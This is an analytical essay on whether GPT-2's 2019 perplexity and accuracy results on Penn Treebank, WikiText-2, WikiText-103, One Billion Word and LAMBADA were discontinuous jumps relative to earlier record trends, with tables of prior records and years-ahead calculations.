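Without dynamic evaluation, the old record-holding model from Gong and colleagues' paper scored 53.31. That wasn't a record, because Takase and colleagues had published a better score a month earlier. If the calculation leaves out Takase's paper and compares 53.31 with Yang's 54.44, GPT-2 comes out 12.5 years ahead of trend on the raw scale and 15.4 years ahead on the logarithmic scale. It passes the ten-year threshold here only because of that omission.

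### Was it a discontinuity?

None of the leads calculated from the actual records reaches ten years. On the long window, even a perfect model would fall short of ten years on the raw scale. On the logarithmic scale, GPT-2 would have needed a perplexity of about 14.7 to reach ten years, which is lower than GPT-3's score.

GPT-2 came much closer to the threshold when measured against the trend over the ten slow months. On the logarithmic scale it needed a perplexity of 34.3, and it missed that by 1.5 points. This near miss is weak evidence, because a robust jump requires an established trend, and the estimate based on these ten months changes by several years when one score moves by 0.4 points.

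The six-year trend is firmer, and GPT-2 was ahead of it, but a burst of progress in 2017 had produced a jump of about the same size. In November 2017, fifteen months before GPT-2, the record was ahead of the July 2012 to July 2017 trend by 1.2 years on the raw scale and 1.9 years on the logarithmic scale, compared with 1.0 and 2.0 for GPT-2. The earlier jump took several papers by researchers working with small LSTMs, while GPT-2 made its jump in one step and without training on the benchmark.

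## Why do WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 give different answers?

Both benchmarks test on the same 60 Wikipedia articles, but GPT-2 cut the WikiText-2 record by more than half, from 39.14 to 18.34, and the WikiText-103 record by only 4%, from 18.3 to 17.48. On WikiText-2, GPT-2 was about 11 to 16 years ahead of the slow trend of the preceding ten months, which is past the ten-year threshold. On WikiText-103, it was at most about seven months ahead. The main reason is that the WikiText-2 record holders were trained on only two million words, while the WikiText-103 record holders were trained on about a hundred million and had already reached a score close to GPT-2's.

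### The WikiText-2 records

Merity and colleagues set the first record in September 2016, in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Their LSTM could pick a word from its vocabulary or use a "pointer" to copy one from the recent text, and it learned during training when to do each. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) got a similar effect without extra training. Its cache stores the LSTM's internal summary of the text at each recent position, together with the word that came next. When the current summary resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of the word stored with it. Enlarging the cache from 100 words to 2,000 lowered perplexity from 81.6 to 68.9.

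The later records came from the same models that set records on Penn Treebank.

| Date | Work | With a pointer, cache or dynamic evaluation | Without any of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Merity and colleagues | 80.8 (pointer) | 100.9 |
| December 2016 | Grave and colleagues | 68.9 (cache) | 99.3 |
| July 2017 | Melis and colleagues | – | 65.9 |
| August 2017 | Merity and colleagues | 52.0 (cache) | 65.8 |
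| September 2017 | Krause and colleagues | 44.3 (dynamic evaluation) | 66.1 |
| November 2017 | Yang and colleagues | 40.68 (dynamic evaluation) | 61.45 |
| August 2018 | Brahma | 40.3 (dynamic evaluation) | 60.5 |
| September 2018 | Gong and colleagues | 39.14 (dynamic evaluation) | 59.73 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | – | 18.34 |

Adapting to the test text through dynamic evaluation cut the perplexity of Krause and colleagues' best model by 33% on WikiText-2, compared with 11% on Penn Treebank. Wikipedia articles repeat their own vocabulary a great deal. Grave and colleagues point out that "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words in the article on tigers but 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia as a whole. The test set is also long compared with the training set, so a model that keeps learning during the test gets up to 12% more text to learn from.

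GPT-2 beat the previous WikiText-2 record by 20.80 perplexity points, or 0.758 in log perplexity, five months after that record was set. Even the long window covers less than three years, because the benchmark was no older than that.

- Raw scale: the record fell by 41.66 points in two years, or 20.83 a year. GPT-2's gain equals 1.00 year of progress, and subtracting 0.42 leaves a lead of 0.6 years.
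- Logarithmic scale: the record fell by 0.725, or 0.362 a year. GPT-2's gain equals 2.09 years of progress, which leaves a lead of 1.7 years.

The last two records appeared a month apart, as on Penn Treebank, so the table also shows a short window starting in November 2017.

| WikiText-2 trend before GPT-2 | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Long window: September 2016 to September 2018 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
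| Short window: November 2017 to September 2018 | 10.8 | 16.0 |
| Last two records exactly: August to September 2018 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

GPT-2 passes the threshold on both scales when measured against the ten-month window, but that window covers a total improvement of only 1.54 points. When Krause and colleagues retrained an earlier record holder from its published code, their score differed from the original by 0.3 points. If the November 2017 record were off by the same amount, GPT-2's raw lead could be anywhere from 9.0 to 13.6 years.

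The long window has the opposite problem, because it makes a ten-year jump impossible. Even a perfect model would have been only 1.4 years ahead on the raw scale and 9.7 on the logarithmic one, because early progress on the new benchmark was so fast. The record fell by half from September 2016 to November 2017, and if it had kept falling by the same percentage each month, it would have reached 19.5 in February 2019. GPT-2 was about five weeks ahead of that trend.

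Much of the early fall came from caches and dynamic evaluation, which GPT-2 did not use. Without them, the models in the table improved from 100.9 to 59.73 over the two years. GPT-2 was 1.6 years ahead of that trend on the raw scale and 4.1 years ahead on the logarithmic scale. Those leads would be shorter if the table is missing any better scores achieved without these methods.

### The WikiText-103 records

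Grave and colleagues also tested their cache on WikiText-103 and reached 40.8. Dauphin and colleagues then got 37.2 with a convolutional network, which processes a stretch of text in parallel instead of word by word. *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling* (Baevski and Auli, 2018) made the biggest improvement with a transformer, the type of network GPT-2 is based on. In January 2019, Zihang Dai and colleagues improved slightly on that result with Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information from one block of text to the next.

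| Date | Work | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Grave and colleagues | 40.8 |
| 2017 | Dauphin and colleagues | 37.2 |
| March 2018 | Merity and colleagues | 33.0 |
| March 2018 | Rae and colleagues | 29.2 |
| September 2018 | Baevski and Auli | 18.7 |
| January 2019 | Dai and colleagues | 18.3 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 17.48 |

Baevski and Auli list the three scores from 2017 and March 2018 in their comparison, and Radford and colleagues list Dai's score.

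Baevski and Auli report 18.7 for a version that used up to 3,072 words at a time, and 20.51 for the same design limited to 512. It isn't certain that both scores were public in September 2018, so the short window below uses each in turn.

GPT-2 lowered the record by 0.82 points (0.046 in log perplexity) one month after the last record. Over the long window, the record fell by 10.8 points (0.385 in log perplexity) a year.

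| WikiText-103 trend before GPT-2 | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Long window: December 2016 to January 2019 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Short window: 18.7 in September 2018 to 18.3 in January 2019 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Short window: 20.51 in September 2018 to 18.3 in January 2019 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

GPT-2 arrived about a month after Transformer-XL and lowered perplexity by 0.82 points, or 0.046 in log perplexity. At the previous pace, the field would have taken about four to six weeks to improve that much, so GPT-2 was almost exactly on the long trend.

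GPT-2's margin over the record was also small compared with the effect of ordinary testing choices. When Baevski and Auli let their 512-word model use 480 words of earlier text before scoring each passage, its perplexity fell from 20.51 to 19.03 with no further training, a drop nearly twice as large as GPT-2's margin. GPT-2 probably wouldn't have set a record without its de-tokenizers, which improved its scores by at least 2.5 points.

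### Two training sets for one test

More than two years before GPT-2, Grave and colleagues had shown how much the training set matters. They trained nearly the same LSTM on both benchmarks, changing mainly a few training settings and the method for handling the larger vocabulary. Its perplexity was 99.3 with two million words of training text and 48.7 with 103 million. That is a fall of 0.71 in log perplexity, close to GPT-2's gain of 0.76 on WikiText-2. They noted that the plain LSTM trained on the larger set strongly outperformed more sophisticated methods trained on the smaller one, so they recommended comparing methods on larger datasets.

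An LSTM with a cache, trained on the larger WikiText-103 set, reached a perplexity of 40.8 in December 2016. Models trained only on WikiText-2 didn't reach about the same score, 40.68, until November 2017.

The gap later widened. Between November 2017 and September 2018, the WikiText-2 record fell by 4%. On the same articles, the WikiText-103 record fell by half, from 37.2 to 18.7, or by 45% if the 20.51 score is used. Language modelling was improving very quickly in those ten months. Progress slowed only for models confined to two million words, and that slowdown makes GPT-2 look 11 to 16 years ahead.

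As on Penn Treebank, the record holders were small networks that needed heavy regularisation. The 2017 and 2018 record holders had about 35 million parameters, while Baevski and Auli's model had 247 million. When Brahma removed the regularisation from one of the smaller models, its validation perplexity rose from 68.6 to 142.7. He also found that his technique was less useful on a much larger dataset.

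GPT-2 had about 3,000 times as much training text as WikiText-2 supplies, but only about 60 times as much as WikiText-103. The smaller versions of GPT-2 make the effect clearer:

| Model | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 | One Billion Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 29.41 | 37.50 | 75.20 |
| 345 million | 22.76 | 26.37 | 55.72 |
| 762 million | 19.93 | 22.05 | 44.58 |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 18.34 | 17.48 | 42.16 |
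| Old record | 39.14 | 18.3 | 21.8 |

The smallest GPT-2 model would have counted as a big improvement on WikiText-2, where its perplexity was 25% below the record, but not on WikiText-103. On the same articles in their WikiText-103 form, its perplexity was twice the record and slightly worse than the score Dauphin and colleagues had reported in 2017.

The two forms of the test aren't interchangeable, though, because the unknown-word marker replaces about 6,400 words of the test text in WikiText-2 and about 1,000 in WikiText-103. Rare words are hard to predict, but a model trained on the benchmark can learn where the marker tends to appear. GPT-2's training data, WebText, contains the marker only 26 times, according to Radford and colleagues. These differences may explain why the smallest model did better on WikiText-2 while the largest did better on WikiText-103. GPT-2's own two scores are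 so close partly by luck.

But formatting can't explain why one old record was twice the other. The two old records differ by 0.76 in log perplexity, while the two forms differ by at most 0.24 for any of the four models. WikiText-103 was also the harder form for three of the four models, yet its record holders had much lower perplexity.

If researchers had kept one record for these 60 articles and allowed any amount of other text for training, the record before GPT-2 would have been about 18.3, and GPT-2 would have been roughly on trend. Its large lead on WikiText-2 mostly measures the benefit of training on more than that benchmark's training set, a benefit the WikiText-103 models already had. GPT-2 did achieve something those models hadn't, because Wikipedia pages were removed from its training text, while they trained on Wikipedia articles like those in the test.

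### Does the explanation hold on One Billion Word?

If the old WikiText-2 record was easy to beat because the training set was small, GPT-2 should do worse against models trained on even more text similar to the test set. One Billion Word has about 768 million words of training text, over seven times as much as WikiText-103, and GPT-2 did not beat the earlier record there.

GPT-2's score of 42.16 would have been competitive in 2013, when Chelba and colleagues reached 43.8. If the trend runs from their result to Transformer-XL's 21.8, GPT-2 was 4.8 years behind it on the raw scale and 4.9 years behind on the logarithmic scale, by the standard calculation.

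Across the three benchmarks, GPT-2 thus did worse as the training set grew, as expected. It won by a wide margin with 2 million words, won narrowly with 103 million and lost heavily with 768 million. Penn Treebank fits this pattern less well. It has the smallest training set, yet GPT-2 gained less there than on WikiText-2, probably because Penn Treebank's text is lower-case and unpunctuated.

Radford and colleagues also attributed the loss to the random order of the sentences, which affects every model, including the ones trained on the benchmark. With the same basic design and a 512-word limit, Baevski and Auli's transformer had a perplexity of 20.51 on WikiText-103 and 25.58 on One Billion Word, although it had far more training text for the second. But the shuffling probably hurt GPT-2 more. Baevski and Auli trained their model on individual sentences for this test, so it had learned to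 predict sentences without context, while GPT-2 had learned from whole web pages.

A rough calculation suggests that the amount of training text isn't enough to explain why GPT-2 fell short of the record on One Billion Word. WikiText-103 supplies 49 times as much training text as WikiText-2, and its old record was 0.76 lower in log perplexity, or about 0.135 for each doubling of the text. One Billion Word has nearly three doublings more text than WikiText-103, which at the same rate would improve the specialised models by about 0.39. GPT-2 went from 0.05 better than the record on WikiText-103 to 0.66 worse on One Billion Word, a change of 0.71. The extra text therefore accounts for roughly half the change, and perhaps less, since each doubling usually helps less than the one before. Shuffling, unusual formatting and the difference between news and general web text have to account for the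 rest.

Specialised models may also benefit from text that appears in both the training and test sets. Radford and colleagues measured the share of eight-word sequences in each test set that also occur in the benchmark's own training set. It was 0.66% for WikiText-2, 9.09% for WikiText-103 and 13.19% for One Billion Word. One of the 60 test articles in WikiText-103 appears in full in its training set. The WikiText-2 record holders had little overlap to benefit from.

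A cleaner test would be to restore the original order of the One Billion Word sentences, or shuffle those of WikiText-103, and score the same models on both versions. Without such a test, the One Billion Word result supports the explanation based on training text, but can't show exactly how much of GPT-2's loss that explanation accounts for.

### The larger step in 2018

The biggest improvement on WikiText-103 came five months before GPT-2, when Baevski and Auli lowered the record perplexity by 36%, from 29.2 to 18.7. Their gain in log perplexity was about ten times GPT-2's.

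Baevski and Auli's experiments show roughly where the improvement came from. A transformer with a standard way of representing words had a perplexity of 24.92, 4.3 points better than the record. The next 4.4 points came from the "adaptive" representations in the paper's title. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and Baevski and Auli used 1,024 numbers for each of the 20,000 most common words, 256 for each of the next 40,000 and only 64 for each of the remaining 200,000 or so. This leaves the model fewer parameters with which to memorise rare words. They also used the same lists for reading words and predicting them. Using longer stretches of text gave the last 1.8 points, bringing the perplexity to 18.7.

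From December 2016 to March 2018, the record perplexity fell by 9.3 points a year, or 0.268 a year in log perplexity. The transformer's score came six months after that of Rae and colleagues.

| Result | Trend used | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baevski and Auli, 18.7 | December 2016 to March 2018 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Baevski and Auli, 20.51 | December 2016 to March 2018 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
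| GPT-2, 17.48 | December 2016 to March 2018 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2, 17.48 | December 2016 to January 2019 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Moving the March 2018 date by three months in either direction changes the 2018 leads by at most 0.6 years. These leads are modest because the record had already been falling quickly, but they are larger than GPT-2's lead over the full trend.

The third row compares GPT-2 with the trend before transformers, leaving out the two records in between. Even then, GPT-2 was only about a year ahead on the logarithmic scale, slightly less than Baevski and Auli were with their perplexity of 18.7. Their model had less than a sixth as many parameters as GPT-2 and was trained in 67 hours on eight graphics processors.

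## Was the LAMBADA result a large jump or a small one?

GPT-2 cut the LAMBADA perplexity record from 99.8 to 8.63, but it raised the accuracy record by only four points, from 59.23% to 63.24%. The accuracy gain was roughly on trend, at most half a year ahead. The perplexity gain could equal almost any number of years of earlier progress, because the previous record fell sharply in 2016 and then barely moved. The two old records also belonged to different kinds of program. Compared only with earlier language models, GPT-2 was about three years ahead on both accuracy and log perplexity.

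### The perplexity record

Paperno and colleagues published the LAMBADA dataset and the first scores on it in June 2016. Their best perplexity was 768, from a model that counted short word sequences and had a cache. Six months later, Grave and colleagues added their own cache to an LSTM and lowered its perplexity on LAMBADA's validation set from 4,088 to 138.

Radford and colleagues credit that paper with the record of 99.8, but its results table gives 138 for LAMBADA. The same table gives 99.9 for text8, a different benchmark, so 99.8 may be a mistake. It could also be a real LAMBADA score from a different weighting of the cache, since Grave and colleagues tried several and found that LAMBADA and ordinary passages needed different ones. If 138 is right, GPT-2 cut the record by a factor of 16 instead of nearly 12.

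*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reported the next score. Its model is a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, a number of times that varies from word to word.

| Date | Language model | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Paperno and colleagues, LSTM | 5,357 | 0% |
| June 2016 | Paperno and colleagues, word counts with cache | 768 | 0.1% |
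| December 2016 | Grave and colleagues, LSTM with cache | 138 (or 99.8) | – |
| July 2018 | Dehghani and colleagues, Universal Transformer | 134 (142 on the test passages) | 19% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, without a filter on its answers | 8.63 | 52.66% |

The standard calculation gives very different results depending on which of these scores define the trend. The last two rows below use development-set scores for the Universal Transformer and the 2016 cache.

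| Trend before GPT-2 | Years ahead, raw | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 (768) to December 2016 (99.8) | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| June 2016 (768) to July 2018 (134) | −0.2 | 2.7 |
| December 2016 (138) to July 2018 (134) | 49 | 147 |

In the first row, the record falls by a factor of 7.7 in six months. At that pace, it would have reached 1, a perfect score, in early 2018, so even a perfect model in February 2019 would have been a year behind trend.

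In the last row, the record falls by four points in 19 months, which makes GPT-2 a historically large discontinuity. But Dehghani and colleagues list the 2016 score as 139 instead of 138, and that one-point difference shrinks the logarithmic lead from 147 years to 118. If the true record was 99.8, the Universal Transformer didn't improve on it, so the prior rate of progress is zero and the formula gives no result.

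The middle row is the most usable of the three, although it averages a plunge and a standstill.

### Why perplexity plunged and then stalled

Much of the drop came from repetition within LAMBADA passages. The missing word appears earlier in the passage in more than 80% of them, compared with about 14% of ordinary passages from the same novels. A cache favours recent words, so it helps greatly on LAMBADA, but it made Grave and colleagues' LSTM worse on the ordinary passages, raising perplexity from 94 to 129.

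A program with no knowledge of English could have exploited the same fact. Suppose it splits 80% of its probability equally among the 75 words of the passage and the other 20% equally among a vocabulary of 60,000 words. If 83% of the passages contain the answer once and the rest don't contain it, the program gives the answer a probability of about 1/94 when it is in the passage and 1/300,000 when it isn't. The program's perplexity would be about 370, less than half the best score of June 2016. A fall from 768 to 138 is therefore weak evidence of how fast language modelling was improving.

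The standstill is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that language models made no progress on LAMBADA or that hardly anyone measured their perplexity on it. There is some evidence for both.

Dehghani and colleagues list only one earlier perplexity for comparison, the 2016 one, which suggests that few people were reporting perplexity on LAMBADA. Language models were improving on other benchmarks, though. On WikiText-103, for instance, the record perplexity more than halved over roughly the same period.

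But models trained only on the novels supplied with LAMBADA seem not to have improved. An LSTM trained by Dehghani and colleagues had a perplexity of 5,174 on the test passages, about the same as the LSTM of 2016. An ordinary transformer did even worse, at 7,321. Both did respectably on ordinary passages, with perplexities of 138 and 142. A newer type of network wasn't enough to solve the test passages, which Paperno and colleagues had picked for being hard.

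### The accuracy record

Researchers competed mostly on accuracy, and language models weren't in the lead. In June 2016 the best accuracy was 7.3%, from a program that picked a random capitalised word from the passage. It got some answers right because 48% of all the answers are names.

That October, *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) treated LAMBADA as a comprehension test in which the program picks its answer from the passage. It used neural readers, networks that locate the answer to a question in a text, with the unfinished last sentence as the question. A simple reader weights each position in the passage by how well it fits the gap, then adds up the weights for each distinct word. If "julie" occurs at three positions with weights of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, its total is 0.45.

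Chu and colleagues trained their reading-comprehension models on about 1.6 million passages from other novels, all chosen so that the answer appeared in the passage. The best model reached 49.0%, a rise of almost 42 points in four months and about ten times GPT-2's gain.

The readers can only answer with a word from the passage, which rules out 19% of the answers according to Radford and colleagues. They were also poor at ordinary text. On unfiltered passages, the best reader predicted 9.3% of last words correctly, while the plain LSTM of Paperno and colleagues predicted 21.9%. The systems that held the accuracy record could not have appeared in the perplexity series, because a reader that gives a missing answer zero probability has infinite perplexity on LAMBADA.

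Later work mostly tried to help readers keep track of characters. *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) raised the record to 51.6%. *Neural Models for Reasoning over Multiple Mentions using Coreference* (Dhingra, Jin and colleagues, 2018) used separate software to find words that refer to the same person, such as "Mary" and "she", and linked them inside the network. Dehghani and colleagues also tested their Universal Transformer as a reader.

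GPT-2 beat a record set by Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018) in *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*. They gave a simplified reading-comprehension model information such as which words were people and who was probably speaking each line of dialogue. They also trained it to predict names that recur in the passage. In one of their examples, Julie and Amy are talking in a car, and the last word is the name of the person being addressed. The basic model answered "amy", the speaker, but after the extra training it answered "julie".

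| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Paperno and colleagues, random capitalised word | 7.3% |
| October 2016 | Chu and colleagues | 49.0% |
| March 2017 | *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* | 51.6% |
| April 2018 | Dhingra and colleagues | 55.69% |
| July 2018 | Dehghani and colleagues, as a reader | 56.25% |
| October 2018 | Hoang and colleagues | 59.23% |
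| February 2019 | GPT-2, unfiltered | 52.66% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, filtered | 63.24% |

From October 2016 to October 2018, the LAMBADA record rose by 10.23 points, or 5.1 a year. At that rate, GPT-2's gain of 4.01 points equals 0.78 years of progress. It came four months after the last record, so GPT-2 was 0.5 years ahead of trend. At the rate between the last two records, 11.9 points a year, GPT-2 was on trend. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the error rate, as AI Impacts did for ImageNet, changes the 0.5-year lead only to 0.6 years. If the trend instead starts in June 2016, with the baseline that picks a random capitalised word, GPT-2 was 0.2 years behind.

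Small changes in training could produce gains as large as GPT-2's. Dhingra and colleagues retrained the type of reader that had scored 49.0% and got 53.98%, before adding any links between words. Hoang and colleagues' basic reader scored 55.6%, while Chu and colleagues had got 41.4% from a similar design.

A ten-year jump was impossible on this measure, because even a program that answered every question correctly would have been only 7.6 years ahead of the two-year trend.

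### The function-word filter

GPT-2 needed a filter on its answers to set its accuracy record. Radford and colleagues found that most of its mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but couldn't end it. For instance, "the" can follow "It almost made up for the lack of", but it can't end the sentence. Nothing in GPT-2's input indicated that the next word had to be the last one.

The team therefore barred GPT-2 from answering with very common words, known as stop words. This added 10.6 points to its accuracy, more than twice its margin over the old record.

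The filter seems fair enough in a comparison with the readers, which had an even stronger hint. They were trained on passages where the answer was always the last word, and they chose from a few dozen words instead of a whole vocabulary. Radford and colleagues note that limiting GPT-2 to words from the passage would have lowered its score, because it could also answer with words that weren't there.

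But the filter means GPT-2's score can't be compared with those of earlier language models, most of which didn't use one. Restricting the possible answers can raise a score substantially. When Chu and colleagues limited an LSTM to words from the passage that weren't stop words, it got 9.2% right, whereas Paperno and colleagues' unrestricted LSTM had got none. Dehghani and colleagues' results show an even larger effect from changing the task. The Universal Transformer scored 19% as a language model and 56.25%, about 37 points more, on the reading-comprehension version.

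Without the filter, GPT-2 would not have set an overall record. Its score of 52.66% would have been a record in 2017, but by February 2019 it was 1.6 years behind the long trend and 0.9 years behind the short one.

### GPT-2 against earlier language models

The best earlier language model had 19% accuracy, so GPT-2's unfiltered score was 33.7 points higher. The language model record had risen from 0.1% in June 2016 to 19% in July 2018, or 9.1 points a year. At that rate, GPT-2's gain would have taken 3.7 years. It took seven months, which puts GPT-2 3.1 years ahead of trend.

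| GPT-2's score | Compared with | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 63.24%, filtered | All systems, October 2016 to October 2018 | 0.5 |
| 63.24%, filtered | All systems, July to October 2018 | 0.0 |
| 52.66%, unfiltered | All systems, October 2016 to October 2018 | −1.6 |
| 52.66%, unfiltered | All systems, July to October 2018 | −0.9 |
| 52.66%, unfiltered | Language models, June 2016 to July 2018 | 3.1 |

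This is close to the 2.7 years from log perplexity over the same two years. The elevenfold improvement in perplexity and the four-point improvement in accuracy therefore seem to conflict largely because they were measured against different kinds of system. The previous perplexity record was held by a language model, and the accuracy record by a specialised reader that was already much better at this task.

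The metrics also explain some of it. Accuracy depends only on a model's first choice, while perplexity depends on the probability of the right word even when the model ranks it hundredth. In the 2016 tests, adding a cache to the word-count model cut its perplexity from 3,125 to 768 but left its accuracy at 0.1%. The 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 15.60, less than a sixth of the old record, but its accuracy of 55.48% was below the old accuracy record.

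The three-year estimate is shaky because it rests on two accuracy scores, and the first is practically zero. It also depends on what counts as a language model's score. One of Chu and colleagues' restricted models, which combined word counts with a cache, had already reached 11.8% in October 2016. If the trend starts there, progress to 19% looks much slower and GPT-2's lead grows to 7.6 years. If we also use GPT-2's filtered score, the lead is 10.2 years, just over the threshold. But that figure mixes restricted, unrestricted and filtered answers, so I wouldn't call the result a discontinuity on that basis.

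### Later tests and different versions

GPT-2's accuracy record lasted at least several months. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*, which came out in November 2019, still gives 63.24% as the best score.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that GPT-2 became more accurate on LAMBADA after further training on passages from novels, with added information about which words referred to the same person or thing. The improvement was clearest on nouns and names. These results don't change the 2019 score, because the model was no longer working zero-shot, but they suggest that GPT-2 hadn't reached its limit on this task.

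LAMBADA scores from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers report accuracy on the development passages and others on the test passages, and the two sets come from different novels. On the reading-comprehension version of the task, the Universal Transformer scored 58.31% on the development passages and 56.25% on the test passages. That difference is about half of GPT-2's margin over the previous best result.

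The text also circulates in different formats. Paperno and colleagues print their examples with capitals and normal punctuation, while Hoang and colleagues print theirs in lower case, with "don't" split into "do" and "n't". The first format should be easier for a model trained on ordinary web pages, especially since capitals help to identify names. If the de-tokenizers lowered perplexity on LAMBADA by 5 points, the largest gain Radford and colleagues report, GPT-2 would have scored about 13.6 without them, still a sevenfold improvement on 99.8. Formatting could matter more for the accuracy record, where the margin was only four points.

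### How well do people do?

OpenAI estimated human performance on LAMBADA at a perplexity of about 1 to 2 and an accuracy of over 95%, but gave no source for these figures. The people who helped build the dataset only guessed words, and nobody asked them for the probabilities needed to calculate a perplexity.

Chu and colleagues tested one native English speaker on 100 development passages, and the speaker got 86 right. Two people had already guessed the final word of each passage during the filtering, so the result estimates how often a third person would agree. The sample is small, but the score was at least measured, and it is well below OpenAI's figure.

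Accuracy can be roughly converted into perplexity. Suppose a person gives their first guess a probability of 86%, is right 86% of the time, and spreads the remaining 14% equally over ten other words, which include the answer whenever the first guess is wrong. Their perplexity would be about 2.1. At 95% accuracy, the same assumptions give about 1.4, so OpenAI's range is plausible, though perhaps a little optimistic. GPT-2's perplexity of 8.63 was much worse than human performance on any of these estimates. GPT-3 later lowered the zero-shot score to 3.0.

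## Is it fair to compare a zero-shot model with models trained for each test?

The comparison is fair if the aim is to find which program predicts a text best, however it learned to. It is less fair as a measure of progress in designing language models, because GPT-2 and the record holders learned from different text. Zero-shot testing made GPT-2's scores worse, but its extra training data made them better, and on the smaller benchmarks the extra data probably had the larger effect.

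Most of the leads calculated so far compare GPT-2 with all published records, as Radford and colleagues did. A reader who finds that unfair could compare it with a narrower group of models, but no such group gives a usable number of years.

| Models compared | Earlier scores on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 | Verdict on GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All published records | Many | On the long trends, 1.0 to 2.0 years ahead on Penn Treebank, 0.6 to 1.7 on WikiText-2 and on trend on WikiText-103 |
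| Only models trained on the benchmark's own text | Many | GPT-2 doesn't qualify |
| Only models with extra training data, fine-tuned or not | None | No trend to compare it with |
| Only zero-shot models | None | No trend to compare it with |

### The cost of zero-shot testing

GPT-2 had to infer each benchmark's subject matter, style and formatting from the test text. Radford and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing on held-out pages from WebText, so they didn't adjust its training settings to the benchmarks.

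Researchers later fine-tuned GPT-2 models, and the improvement gives a rough idea of how much zero-shot testing hurt their scores. In *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on adapting transformers, the smallest GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 28.88 on WikiText-103 after fine-tuning. That is 23% below its zero-shot score of 37.50, although the thesis used a version of the articles that keeps the rare words. Fine-tuning helped more on news. In *Knowledge Efficient Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2020), fine-tuning the same model on Gigaword, a large collection of newswire, cut its perplexity from 35.15 to 23.03, or 34%. The next larger model scored 22.78 there without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning lowered perplexity about as much as tripling the number of parameters.

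If the largest GPT-2 had also improved by 23% on WikiText-103, its perplexity would have been about 13.5. That would have put it 0.4 years ahead of the long trend on the raw scale and 0.7 years ahead on the logarithmic scale, instead of exactly on the trend. If it had improved by 34% on Penn Treebank, its perplexity would have been about 23.4. Its lead over the long trend would then have been 2.7 years instead of 1.0 on the raw scale, and 5.8 years instead of 2.0 on the logarithmic scale.

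These estimates are probably generous, because a larger model makes fewer mistakes for fine-tuning to correct, and Penn Treebank has far less training text than Gigaword. But Penn Treebank's formatting is so odd that a model might gain a lot just by adapting to it. Even the generous estimates are below ten years on the long trend. A score of 23.4 would have been 16 to 23 years ahead at the slow pace of the ten months before the old Penn Treebank record.

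### The benefit of extra training data

The transformer design greatly improved results on WikiText-103, where Transformer-XL held the record when GPT-2 came out, but it made no difference on Penn Treebank, which has less than a million words of training text. Papers with Code, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Transformer-XL's Penn Treebank score as 54.55, no better than the 54.44 that Yang and colleagues' LSTM reached in 2017 without dynamic evaluation.

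GPT-2 is also a transformer, so its design alone can't explain its score of 35.76. It was much larger than Transformer-XL's Penn Treebank version, which had 24 million parameters, but the extra size helped only because GPT-2 was also trained on more text.

On WikiText-2, having more training text clearly helped more than zero-shot testing hurt. Grave and colleagues' LSTM improved by 0.71 in log perplexity when they trained it on WikiText-103's training set instead of WikiText-2's. Fine-tuning improved the small GPT-2 by 0.26 on WikiText-103 and 0.42 on Gigaword. On WikiText-103, GPT-2's extra text gave it less of an advantage, while its unfamiliarity with the benchmark still hurt its score.

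### Models trained only on the benchmark's own text

A good argument for excluding GPT-2 altogether is that if every model learns from the same text, a better score must come from a better way of learning. Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom (2019) defend small benchmarks on roughly these grounds in *Mogrifier LSTM*. They complain that researchers often make up for models' limited ability to generalise by "throwing more data at the problem", and doubt that scaling up alone will solve it.

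Making good use of more text is also progress, which weakens this argument. The small LSTMs that held the Penn Treebank record were well suited to a shortage of text, but English text was plentiful in 2019. A comparison that excludes extra data measures how well models learn from very little text, which is narrower than measuring how well computers can predict English.

Records under this rule kept falling after GPT-2, but slowly. Melis and colleagues modified the LSTM so that the incoming word and the network's previous output adjust each other several times before each update. With dynamic evaluation, their model reached 44.8 on Penn Treebank and 38.6 on WikiText-2 in September 2019. The records a year earlier were 46.54 and 39.14, with a few smaller improvements in between.

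The slowdown on Penn Treebank in 2018 lasted longer than ten months. From November 2017 to September 2019, the record for models without extra data fell by 1.6 points a year, only slightly faster than the 1.4 points a year before GPT-2. Measured against this longer period, GPT-2 was 6.4 years ahead on the raw scale and 7.3 years ahead on the logarithmic scale. The same calculation for WikiText-2 gives 18 and 26 years.

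Nobody could have calculated those figures in February 2019. They compare a model that had extra text with the pace of progress among models that didn't, so they mostly measure how much the extra text helped. But they make it less likely that the short-window leads were a fluke of two or three noisy scores.

The models without extra data may never have caught up with GPT-2 on the two small benchmarks. Papers with Code has entries as late as November 2023, and the best scores it lists without extra data are 44.9 on Penn Treebank and 38.6 on WikiText-2. But researchers had largely moved to bigger datasets by then, so this doesn't prove that such models couldn't have matched GPT-2's scores.

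Models trained for WikiText-103 caught up with GPT-2 in four months. *Improving Neural Language Models by Segmenting, Attending, and Predicting the Future* (2019) describes training the published Transformer-XL for one more pass over the benchmark's text, with an added method for predicting phrases. This gave a perplexity of 17.4, just below GPT-2's 17.48.

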